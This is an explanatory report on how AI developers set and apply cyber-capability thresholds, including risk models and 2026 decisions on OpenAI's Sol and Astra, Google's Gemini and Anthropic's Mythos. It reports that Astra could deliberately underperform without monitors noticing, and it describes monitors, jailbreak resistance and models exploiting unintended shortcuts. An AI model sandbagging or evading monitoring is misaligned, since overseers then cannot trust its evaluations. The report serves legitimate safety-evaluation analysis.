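4 + (16 − 10) / (16 − 4) = 4.5

The same calculation for movement gives 2 + (20 − 10) / (20 − 0) = 2.5.

These levels are informative only when compared with a threat model. Irregular points out that different combinations of skills can often lead to the same harm, and that a model poses the risk if it meets the minimum levels for any one combination. Suppose the company's experts have decided that a criminal needs either exploitation at level 4 and movement at level 3, or exploitation at level 5 and movement at level 2. Heron narrowly misses both combinations, so by this method it is below the threshold.

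Yet Heron completed the simulated attack twice. Either the experts set the minimum levels too high, or the simulated network was easier than the ones they had in mind. The company has to find out which is true before it relies on the levels.

The result also depends heavily on the chosen success rate. If the rate is 1 percent instead of 10, Heron's exploitation level is at least 5, because it still succeeds 4 percent of the time at level 5, and its movement level is 2.95. Heron then meets the second combination and crosses the threshold. The company should therefore choose the rate before it sees the curve, and set it low if the attacker can practise in private.

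Irregular accepts that reducing a curve to one number loses information, but notes that decision-makers often need one. The loss can be considerable. A model that always succeeds up to level 4 and always fails above it may get nearly the same overall level as one whose success rate declines gradually from level 1, though the first is far more dependable for an attacker.

### Quantitative risk models

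None of these methods estimates how much harm Heron would do. Murray and colleagues, several of them at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, built models of nine kinds of attack to estimate this, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. In each model, the expected harm per year is:

harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × P × damage per successful attack

P is the probability that an attempt succeeds. The attacker has to complete every step, so P is a product, in which each step's probability assumes that the step before it succeeded:

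P = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step n | step n−1)

Their fullest example is a ransomware gang of about ten people that attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. The middle column below contains the researchers' most likely values for a world without useful AI, and the last contains invented estimates for gangs that use Heron.

| Factor | Without AI | With Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 15 |
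| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 260 |
| Getting in | 60% | 70% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 60% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 70% |
| Exploring the network | 85% | 85% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 65% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 90% |
| Controlling the attack remotely | 90% | 90% |
| Copying the data out | 85% | 85% |
| Encrypting the victim's files | 80% | 80% |
| All nine steps (P) | 6.4% | 8.9% |
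| Successful attacks per year | 128 | 349 |

The chance of success rises by a factor of 1.4, which the researchers call efficacy uplift. The number of attempts rises by a factor of 1.95, called volume uplift. If damage per attack stays the same, total harm rises by a factor of about 2.7, although no single estimate in the table rises by more than half.

Heron is weak at moving through a network, which kept it below the threshold in Irregular's method. That weakness makes no difference here, because these gangs already manage that step 65 percent of the time and use Heron for the steps it does well. The answer changes with the attacker, and the company's threshold doesn't specify which criminals it means.

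#### From benchmark scores to uplift

The estimates for attackers with AI come from experts. The researchers used tasks from two benchmarks. Cybench is a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench uses real vulnerabilities that companies paid people to report. The researchers ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and selected five. They then asked the experts, in effect, what each factor would become if criminals had an AI that could do every task up to a given one. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, giving a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence for every estimate.

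The researchers combine the answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each circle represents an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. The benchmark score is at the top, with arrows to the number of gangs, the chance of getting in and so on, and from those to the total harm. Each quantity has a range of possible values, with a probability assigned to every value.

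A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times, which produces a spread of possible harms instead of a single figure. Drawing every value from the same expert matters because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may well be pessimistic about the others.

Multiplying the best guesses, as in the table, gives only a rough estimate of expected harm. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of gangs, the researchers use a distribution whose mean is (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. If the number of gangs could range from 1 to 40 and was most likely 10, the mean would be 13.5. Several ranges skewed upward like this one can raise the expected harm well above the product of the best guesses.

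Suppose that in 60 percent of the draws for Heron, harm is more than twice the level without AI. If the company has defined "significant help" as a doubling of harm, it can't rule out that Heron has reached the threshold. If it has defined it as a tenfold increase and only 2 percent of draws go that high, it has a case for ruling this out. The company can't use the calculation to choose between these definitions. As Jackson and colleagues put it, deciding what risk is intolerable is a societal question, not a statistical one.

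A Bayesian network also lets the company update its estimates when new evidence arrives. Suppose it gives Heron a 30 percent chance of being able to get past an alert security team, then runs a test with live defenders, which Heron fails. A model with the ability would fail this test 20 percent of the time, and a model without it 95 percent of the time. The chance that Heron has the ability is now:

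(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 8%

That is still above the 5 percent cut-off from the earlier example. If the harness was so poor that even a capable model would have failed 70 percent of the time, the failure is weak evidence and lowers the chance only to 24 percent.

#### Findings and weak points

The AI available in late 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. In all nine, the estimates were significantly higher for an AI that could do every task in both benchmarks than for the late-2025 AI. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more. Sol and Astra have since scored close to the maximum on harder tests, so the estimates for the more capable AI are probably the better guide to the present.

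Some of the assumptions behind these findings are very weak. Because expert time is scarce, the nine experts covered only the ransomware scenario above. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. In the scenario that both estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The human and Claude estimates of the total increase in harm could differ by more than a factor of ten. In two scenarios, Claude's answers implied that late-2025 AI would reduce harm, partly because its ranges were narrower than those of the figures it had started from.

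The link between benchmark scores and real attacks is even weaker, because no data exist to check it. The largest increase was for phishing, a form of social engineering, which neither benchmark tests.

Even the figures for a world without AI contain a good deal of guesswork. To get ten gangs, the researchers started with about 700 ransomware affiliates and assumed that 200 of them were ten-person groups. They estimated that 40 percent of those groups attack companies of the right size, that 40 percent of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 percent of those get in through a software flaw. They estimated the number of attempts per year in three ways, got 150, 350 and 400, and settled on 200.

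The models also assume that each step either succeeds or fails completely, that every attacker has full access to the AI, and that defenders don't respond. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. The models are better suited to finding which estimate matters most. For Heron, that might be the number of new gangs it would attract, which none of the company's tests measures.

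### Fixed rules or judgement

One method puts Heron below the threshold, but the others don't let the company conclude that it is. A company could therefore get the conclusion it wanted by choosing its method after seeing the results, which is the main argument for fixing numerical rules in advance. Under such rules, two models with the same results get the same treatment, and outsiders can check whether the company followed the rules. Jackson and colleagues object that words like "meaningful" and "significant" let thresholds shift as models improve.

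A few companies have tried numerical thresholds. Magic, a developer of coding models, includes a tenfold cut in the cost of finding zero-days in its threshold. OpenAI suggested in an early version of its framework that a model be treated as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out key cyber operations, but later dropped this figure.

A fixed rule can be consistent and still be wrong. A fixed score becomes useless once models score near the maximum on the test, and a company that chooses its own tests can choose ones its model does badly on. Jackson and colleagues themselves prefer thresholds stated as probabilities that change with the evidence over strict cut-offs. But these probabilities still depend on estimates like the ones above, and people may trust them too much. Murray and colleagues answer that published numbers at least let experts see exactly where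 they disagree.

Defenders of judgement can point out that the tests are immature and that models can show abilities nobody anticipated. Sol, for example, spotted an unannounced security fix and had a working exploit about five hours after the fix appeared. An expert reading the log could see the significance of this at once, but no score designed in advance would have captured it.

Experts may notice risks that a company's tests weren't built to find. This is a good reason to let them raise the alarm when the scores look fine, but a much weaker reason to let them dismiss a worrying score. Judgement is most likely to go wrong when a launch date is close and the people judging work for the company that wants to launch. A score above a set cut-off could therefore trigger precautions automatically, and anyone who wanted to lift them would have to give written reasons for others to examine. Experts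 could still call for precautions at any time, whatever the scores. This would keep most of the accountability of a fixed rule while letting the company act on risks outside its tests. It would not help if the company had set the cut-offs too high.

### Who decides

According to the Frontier Model Forum, most frontier developers keep the people who test models separate from those who build them. Some add reviewers who check the testers' methods and ask whether another approach would have led to a different conclusion. For Heron, such a reviewer might ask why the company read the capability level at 10 percent and what would have happened at 1 percent. It also helps to have someone other than the testers make the final decision, because a tester who would be blamed for a delayed launch has a reason to find the results reassuring.

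Developers sometimes write down their methods before testing begins, including the questions, scoring rules, statistical analysis and format of the results. This makes it harder to pick out a convenient result or move a cutoff after seeing the score. The Forum warns that fixing everything in advance is sometimes undesirable in such a young field, because testers often discover design flaws only once the test is running. If half the tasks turn out to be broken, for example, testers should repair them. The company can allow for such changes by recording each one with its reason and, where possible, reporting the result under both the old and new rules.

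Some risk remains after every decision, and the Forum recommends that designated people formally accept it. They need enough authority to stop a release or a training run. If responsibility is spread over several teams, each can assume that another has dealt with the problem, and nobody is accountable for the result. In Heron's case, an executive might sign a statement that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, that no one had tested the model with beginners, and that the company would release it only to vetted customers until a trial was complete. If the trial went badly, there would be a record of who had accepted the risk and on what evidence.

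The same executives must also weigh safety against the company's other priorities, so naming them does not make them impartial. Jackson and colleagues point out that most people exposed to AI-enabled attacks did not choose the risk, and that public opinion is slow to change the standards of those who control the risk. An internal procedure can make a company's decision more careful and easier to trace, but the company still decides how much risk other people should bear.

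## Recent threshold decisions at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

OpenAI announced on June 26, 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol was below its Critical cyber threshold, and on September 1 that GPT-6 Astra had reached it. It applied the same definition of the threshold both times. Google and Anthropic have made comparable decisions under different rules. Google has a warning level below its threshold, and Anthropic restricted a model after replacing the policy that contained its cyber threshold.

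### How OpenAI sorted its tests for Sol

In its July report on the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI gave each of its own cyber tests one of three roles:

| Role | Tests | What OpenAI wanted to find out |
|---|---|---|
| High threshold | Capture-the-flag set, CVE-Bench | Whether the model can solve professional-level puzzles and exploit web applications consistently |
| Critical threshold | VulnLMP | Whether it can find flaws in widely used real software and build working exploits for them |
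| Information only | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-bench Pro | How the models compare at finding flaws and exploiting known ones |

The list didn't include the simulated networks that had been the third test for High in February. There was little doubt that Sol was High, since OpenAI had been treating less capable models as High for months. The open question was whether Sol was Critical, and VulnLMP was the only test meant to determine that. OpenAI also considered its other results, but none of those tests had a score that would have moved Sol to Critical.

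### How VulnLMP worked

VulnLMP was the most open-ended of OpenAI's cyber tests. The model received the source code of widely used, well-defended programs, including browsers, and a harness that let it investigate many leads in parallel for days. It had to choose which parts of a program to attack, build its own tools and work out which of the resulting crashes mattered.

Most of the difficulty lies in that last step. A crash may only stop the program, or it may expose a flaw that lets an attacker take control. VulnLMP therefore treated crashes and error reports only as leads. The model then had to produce an input that reliably caused the problem, and the checking system had to confirm the effect on security without relying on the model's own account. The next stage was an exploitation primitive, such as the ability to read or change memory that should be out of reach. A full exploit chain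 combines these primitives to give the attacker control of the target.

In its best runs, Sol developed the building blocks of an exploit, known as primitives, which let it read or alter protected memory or divert the program from its normal course. It gained this kind of control from one memory flaw that GPT-5.5 could only use to crash the program. But Sol never produced a working exploit of critical severity against any of the programs in their standard configurations. When OpenAI announced Sol in June, it said the model had found bugs and primitives in Chromium (the open-source basis of Chrome) and Firefox but had not completed an exploit chain in either browser.

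OpenAI attributed the failure to poor judgement in exploit development. Sol searched widely enough, but it was bad at deciding which leads to pursue in depth, turning crashes into control of a program, and discarding bugs that could only crash a program.

### From a missing exploit to a rule-out

The first half of the Critical definition requires working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened systems. A single critical-severity exploit would not have been enough to meet this requirement, but if Sol really can't build even one, it doesn't meet it.

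The model's failures in these tests may not mean that it lacks the capability. OpenAI describes the computing budget as high but gives no figure for it, or for the number of programs and runs. Those numbers greatly affect what can be concluded from the failures. By the usual formula for a series of failures, a model that failed on all of ten programs might still be able to exploit about a quarter of similar ones.

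People also supervised Sol's campaigns and redirected them over time, so Sol failed even with more help than the definition allows. This strengthens the rule-out, which concerns a model working without human intervention. It is much less reassuring about a skilled attacker who uses Sol as an assistant, because an experienced exploit developer could supply the judgment Sol lacked about which leads to pursue.

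In Irregular's tests, Sol exploited previously unknown flaws in a widely used database server and a phone operating system. The rule-out therefore depends on the words "all severity levels" and "many" in the threshold. It would fail if the threshold required only a working zero-day exploit in some real product.

VulnLMP is weaker evidence on the second half of the definition, a complete and novel attack on a hardened target. An intruder can get in with a stolen password or through a badly configured server, so a model that can't break a browser might still manage such an attack. OpenAI reported that Sol could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets in testing, but most of the published support comes from outside the company. Irregular found that Sol had limitations against hardened targets, in coordinating an operation and in avoiding discovery. Sol failed all ten attempts at AISI's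 Doing Life range. It also never solved AISI's Zero Energy network, which fits the rule-out too.

OpenAI limited its June finding to "the conditions tested" and acknowledged that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It cited this uncertainty and Sol's broader advance as its reasons for stronger safeguards and a phased release.

The strictest limit on access came from a US government request, not from Sol's High rating, which required safeguards but did not require OpenAI to keep the model from the public. At the government's request, OpenAI began with a preview for a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The company said it did not want this to become the normal procedure, because it kept the best tools from defenders and others.

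### Astra's path to Critical

Less than four weeks passed between the first warning about Astra and its release. OpenAI was still dealing with the Hugging Face intrusion at the time, so that summer's pauses and restrictions had two separate causes. OpenAI says Astra played no part in the intrusion.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| After the July intrusion | Paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back larger runs for future versions longer | To strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment training |
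| August 7 | Announced that it couldn't rule out Critical and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter controls | Early test results and expert assessments |
| August 28 | Restarted a large training run for a future version | The new safety and security requirements were in place |
| September 1 | Announced that Astra met the Critical threshold | Further evidence |
| September 3 | Released Astra | It judged the safeguards sufficient |

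The August 7 measures, not the training pause, are therefore an example of a threshold stopping development. OpenAI had only preliminary evaluations that day, but it acted because the results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. It also promised to work with government agencies and safety organisations on testing, and to give outside testers recommended controls for running risky evaluations.

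### Astra's benchmark results

OpenAI used the same definition in its decisions on Sol and Astra, but it did not test Astra with VulnLMP, which had decided the Sol case. This makes the two models harder to compare directly. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company had retired VulnLMP, along with the two saturated High tests. It replaced them with a larger set of benchmarks and a new series of tests on real software that its own experts supervised.

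The most quoted result was Astra's score of 100 percent on ExploitBench. OpenAI had slightly changed the scoring so that a flaw counts as fully solved if the model runs its own code in any of five attempts. The score therefore means that Astra did this at least once for each of the 41 known V8 flaws. It did so even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested.

OpenAI suspected that Astra's memory of published flaws had inflated its score. In one task, Astra received the description and patch for a 2023 flaw but failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different flaw, published in 2024, and used that one to run its code. Such recall would not help against a target whose flaws nobody has published.

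To remove this advantage, OpenAI built the fresh set, which it describes as 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra exploited a much larger share of them to run its own code than Sol did, and produced far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which gave OpenAI evidence of zero-day discovery from a test designed to measure skill with known flaws.

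Twenty flaws are enough to reveal a large difference between two models, and the dates make memorisation an unlikely explanation. The set is therefore good evidence that Astra's skill at exploitation is genuine. Because all twenty flaws come from one component of one browser, though, the set is weak evidence of how well Astra would do on other targets.

Two of the other tests are relevant to its breadth. SRE-Bench measures reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. Its 262 tasks come from 19 privately written programs, so the answers can't be in the training data. With four attempts per task, Astra solved 99.2 percent and Sol 68.7 percent. The results matter because OpenAI's tests on real software supplied the source code, which attackers often don't have.

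The other is Sandbox Bench, an internal set of 22 challenges built on the kinds of software OpenAI uses in its own systems. The targets are runtimes (software that executes other programs), programs that process files, and proxies that control outgoing traffic. Astra broke 10 of the 22 and Sol broke 1. All but one of the flaws were zero-days (previously unknown flaws), so at least nine of Astra's successes involved zero-days.

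### The browser and the operating system

For the tests on real software, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools. Astra also had web access and could run up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of a task. The experts could intervene for safety and check the results, but they weren't allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. This removed the guidance that had made the VulnLMP results harder to interpret.

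The first target was a browser. After 29 hours Astra had a working exploit chain that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then discovered that the test build lacked some of the defences in the public product. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official stable release, which took another 12 hours. An attacker could have used the exploit to run commands on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious web page in that browser.

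The second target was the kernel of an operating system in a hardened configuration. Within 12 hours, Astra had found several unknown flaws and built an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. On September 1, OpenAI wrote that Astra had chained multiple flaws together, but two days later it wrote in the system card that Astra had used one of them. The outcome is the same in both accounts, but the discrepancy makes it harder to judge how difficult the exploit was.

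OpenAI probably based its judgement mainly on these tests, although it said only that it had weighed the evidence "all together". The ExploitBench score was suspect, the fresh set covered one component, and ExploitGym supplies flaws that are already known. Only the browser and operating system tests required Astra to do everything in the first half of the definition, from finding an unknown flaw to producing a working exploit in hardened software. Sol had failed at the same kind of task in June. The set-up may explain part of the difference, and OpenAI hasn't reported how Sol would do with 64 subagents and the same instructions.

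The 29-hour exploit worked only on a weakened browser, and Astra attacked the official release only after the experts told it to change its target. This is a weak objection to the result, because the experts did not tell Astra how to defeat the new target. They could have named the official release in their first instruction, and Astra would then have needed no help to do the same work.

### Whether two systems are "many"

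The condition on the number of systems is harder to meet. OpenAI's own tests showed success against only two products that it calls hardened, so the finding needs either more cases or an argument that these two results extend to other systems.

Each group of additional cases has a weakness. The two V8 zero-days affect part of a browser, but outsiders can't tell whether it is the browser from the expert-led test because OpenAI is withholding product names. Sandbox Bench adds ten targets, but OpenAI says its security does not depend on that software because further layers contain it. Irregular's FrontierCyber results add zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, including one that let someone without an account read and change any data in a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, and Astra solved none of the seven elite challenges.

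Defeating both a browser and a kernel is stronger evidence of broad capability than two successes would usually be, because the two do different jobs and security researchers have studied both kinds of software for years. A single faulty component shared by both is unlikely to explain the successes. A model that defeats each in less than two days can probably defeat a good number of less closely studied systems. But this is an inference, and the results on the elite challenges are evidence against it.

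OpenAI could also have relied on the second half of the definition. In the browser test, Astra received only a goal and devised a complete route from a web page to control of the computer. That may not count as an "end-to-end" cyberattack, because the target was a single product rather than an organisation's network. OpenAI didn't state which half of the definition Astra had met.

Even so, the designation was not a mistake. A developer that can't rule out Critical has to treat the model as Critical for most purposes, and two complete exploits made it almost impossible to rule out. If OpenAI had insisted on exploits against ten hardened products before designating the model Critical, it would have spent weeks on testing that would hardly have changed its safeguards. The decision will cause problems later, because the next model's assessors will have no stated number of systems to compare it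 with, and a different company could look at similar evidence and conclude that its model had not reached "many".

### What the Critical finding changed

OpenAI's framework allows the release of a model rated Critical, but requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm both during development and afterwards. This is how Astra could reach the public two days after the announcement.

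OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra, tightened access to them and monitored all internal use in which the model could operate tools. The monitors can alert staff, who can stop the work. A new version must also pass an alignment evaluation and go through a period of restricted use before employees can use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced most of these controls in August, when Critical was only a possibility, so the September finding mostly confirmed existing controls.

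For outside users, OpenAI trained Astra to better resist jailbreaks. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. The gap may overstate the improvement, because OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts by attacking earlier models. OpenAI gives accounts that look risky a version of Astra that refuses even some requests with legitimate uses. Another system monitors the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, and can pause or end the task.

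The most advanced cyber functions went first to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow through Daybreak Blue. OpenAI measured how much difference this access makes:

| Type of request | Astra by default | Astra with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Building an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
| Simulating an attack on a system the user is responsible for | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |

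The default model therefore does little to help defenders prove that a flaw matters, which they need to do when deciding what to patch first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the company acknowledged this drawback for businesses and agencies. Approved users also face limits. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of a separate set of advanced cyber requests.

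OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra could deliberately underperform when testers told it to, without the company's monitors noticing. This weakens any future claim that a model of this class is below a threshold, because such a claim depends on the model's failures being genuine. The Critical finding is unaffected, because a model can't fake a working exploit by underperforming.

### Google's alert threshold

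Google calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. The only cyber level in its Gemini 3 Pro assessment was Uplift Level 1, which a model reaches if its help adds expected harm on a severe scale. Google also sets a lower alert threshold to give warning that a model may cross the critical level before the next full assessment.

Google needs the warning because it doesn't fully assess every version of a model. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first release outside the company. Later versions get another only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for safety. For example, if experts put the critical level at 80 on some scale, and models usually gained up to 15 points between assessments, a warning at 65 would give Google time to respond. If models began to gain 25 points, Google would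 have to test more often or lower the warning level to 55.

When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response. It usually adds safeguards, but if it finds that the model is still far below the critical level, it can raise the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable when the test has proved easier than experts believed. However, it also lets Google clear an alert without doing anything about the model, so outsiders need to see the evidence that the model is still far below the critical level.

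Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is the clearest published case. Testers gave the model the 12 hardest of the 50 challenges from the bottleneck study by Rodriguez and colleagues. An experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash had solved 1 of the 12 in that study. The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. The testers made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. This method suits ruling out a capability because an attacker can also try repeatedly.

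In two of the 11, the model found a shortcut the designers did not intend. Google's experts read the logs, concluded that the model could probably have solved both properly, and made the cautious choice to count them. Excluding them would have left 9 of 12, still well above the previous models.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 challenges, which put it over Google's alert threshold. Google then tested whether the model had also reached the critical level, using 13 new challenges that each simulate a complete multi-stage attack. Gemini 3 Pro finished none of them. Google concluded that the model was below the critical level and released it, but kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution.

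Google's reasoning resembles OpenAI's for Sol. In both cases the model did very well on tests of separate skills, and the company cleared it because it failed a harder test that required combining them. Google, unlike OpenAI, stated the number of tasks in its harder test, but failing all 13 establishes little. If the challenges are a fair sample of such attacks, the result is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a model that could complete up to about 21 percent of them (1 − 0.05^(1/13)). Google also described the results as preliminary.

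The alert had already lost much of its value. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to trigger it, and Gemini 3 Pro did so again. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry in a tracker of company policies, records the same finding for that model, with the critical level still not reached. An alert that each new model triggers no longer distinguishes between them, and a test with one unsolved task left can't measure further progress. A first success on the harder challenges would be a more useful warning.

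Google also has a rule that if the evidence, with a safety margin, doesn't rule out the critical level, it labels the model as one that may have reached that level and applies safeguards accordingly. OpenAI did something close to this with Astra on August 7. Google's framework requires it to protect the weights of a model at a critical cyber level, but it requires safeguards against misuse only for external release, so internal use and further development can continue without them. OpenAI, by contrast, stopped internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new controls.

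### Google's Gemini 4 releases

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, keeps the critical capability levels and pairs the assessment with outside testing. It also covers the Fairwind Program, a trusted-access scheme. In assessing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Google separately considers whether the model recognised that it was being tested or whether it deliberately underperformed.

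Later that month Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon and offered it first to vetted cyber defenders through Fairwind. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model scored 88.2 percent on SEC-bench Pro, the test of finding flaws in JavaScript engines. The best system in the benchmark's original paper scored 58 percent, but the tasks and grader have since changed, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

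The restricted launch doesn't show that Carbon had reached the critical level. Google applies cyber safeguards to models that have only set off the alert, and a company may have good reasons to give defenders a head start whatever the formal rating. SEC-bench Pro can't show whether Carbon had reached that level either, because a model can pass by triggering a flaw without completing an attack.

### Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview

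In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that every member's framework identified advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Later that month Anthropic adopted a policy with no cyber threshold, so the description no longer fit its framework well.

Anthropic nevertheless made one of the year's most restrictive cyber decisions. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for an ordinary launch, and gave access to the participants in Project Glasswing, an initiative to secure widely used software. Anthropic backed the project with up to $100 million in credits for using its models. It justified the decision by citing what it called a leap in the ability to find vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them.

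Anthropic would have had trouble ruling out that Mythos Preview met the old policy's threshold, which gave chains of zero-day exploits as an example. Two companies in the project, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, reported that the model could combine minor flaws into a serious exploit. So the old threshold might have led to much the same restrictions, but with a formal finding that outsiders could examine.

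### Epoch AI's review of the evidence

Some observers suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks, and no disaster had followed GPT-5.5's release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence and considered the two skills separately.

For exploit development, the group combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and plotted the scores of successive models. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

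The review also gives two reasons why the two models had looked equal. First, some of the published comparisons used the earlier of two versions of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that partners received in April was much stronger. Second, many of the first comparisons relied on nearly saturated benchmarks. Newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym showed the difference.

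An index like this depends on judgements about what each score means. For example, ExploitGym's designers estimated that only 60 to 70 percent of the benchmark's flaws can be exploited, even with the standard defences off. Epoch AI therefore treated 65 percent as the maximum score, so the 157 tasks that Mythos Preview solved count as about 27 percent of what was possible, instead of 17 percent of the whole test. Epoch AI found that its results held for any maximum of 50 percent or more.

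The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Among 21 organisations with access to Mythos Preview, newly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But companies' spending on the search had also risen sharply. If an older model finds one serious flaw for every $10,000 of use, raising the budget from $1 million to $3.6 million would produce all of May's increase without a better model.

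The best check would be to give an old and a new model the same code and budget and count the confirmed flaws each finds. Without such an experiment, the most informative case is curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program that its developers had already examined with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it was notably better than the earlier tools. The security company AISLE said that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, though recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

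Curl is a single program with unusually few flaws left, so a better model may have had nothing more to find. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models had been too, and that its practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. Those improvements save human reviewers a great deal of work.

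The review therefore strongly supports the half of Anthropic's claim about exploit development, but only weakly supports the other half. Exploit development matters more for a decision about access because it turns a list of bugs into attacks. Anthropic followed in June with Mythos 5, which it says scored only modestly higher than Mythos Preview on cyber tests.

### The decisions compared

| Model | Evidence used | Rule applied | Conclusion | Consequence |
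|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | VulnLMP, supported by benchmarks and outside tests | OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds | High; Critical ruled out | Stronger safeguards; limited preview at the government's request, then general release |
| GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | Exploits for a browser and an operating system, 20 recent flaws, benchmarks, Irregular's tests | The same thresholds | "Cannot rule out" Critical, then Critical | Paused internal work, stricter controls, delayed release, restricted cyber functions |
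| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 11 of 12 hard challenges solved; 0 of 13 complete attacks | Google's alert threshold and critical level | Alert reached, critical level not reached | General release with continued safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Discovery and exploitation of flaws in real software | No cyber threshold in the new policy | Too dangerous for an ordinary launch | Access for selected partners |

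The evidence in the table comes from different tests, but CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long operations, allows a rough comparison across all three companies. Epoch AI lists Google's 13 new challenges under this benchmark, and Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that the companies' scores are comparable. The average completion rate was 0 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, 28 percent for Sol, 29 percent for Mythos Preview, 37 percent for Mythos 5 and 59 percent for Astra. The number of scenarios has varied between about 10 and 13, so a difference of a few points isn't meaningful.

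The companies' decisions match the order at its two ends. Google cleared the model that finished nothing, and OpenAI gave its top rating to the one that finished most. In the middle, Sol and Mythos Preview had almost the same score, and OpenAI called Sol competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench at about a third of the output. But OpenAI released Sol to the public within weeks, while Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners.

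Both choices are defensible. OpenAI had three more months to build safeguards, and by July defenders had used Mythos Preview to fix many of the flaws that such models find. But the difference did not come from the models' measured abilities, and a reader who knew only that one was restricted and the other was not would wrongly conclude that the restricted model was more dangerous.

The written rules would also require different things of the companies if they wanted to be less careful next time. OpenAI would have to explain why a model like Astra was not Critical, and Google would have to show that a model over the alert threshold was still below the critical level. Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview, but could have released it generally without breaching any cyber threshold in its policy.

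## Outside testing and revision after release

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each judged their own models under rules they wrote. Outside evaluators can check these judgements, and evidence from real use can later overturn them.

### What outside evaluators need

An outside evaluator loses no money if a launch is late, and it may have tests that the company lacks, as AISI and Irregular did for Astra. But how much it can establish depends largely on what the company provides.

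The evaluator needs a version of the model without safeguards, and enough time to find a good harness and make repeated attempts. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

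Test results alone don't show whether a benchmark's answers were in the training data or whether the company trained the model on similar tasks, but training records can.

If evaluators have no right to publish, only the company learns of an unfavourable result. But immediate publication can be dangerous in cybersecurity, because a report may reveal an unfixed weakness. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. Such a delay is reasonable if it has a fixed end, but without one the company can launch the model before anyone else reads the finding.

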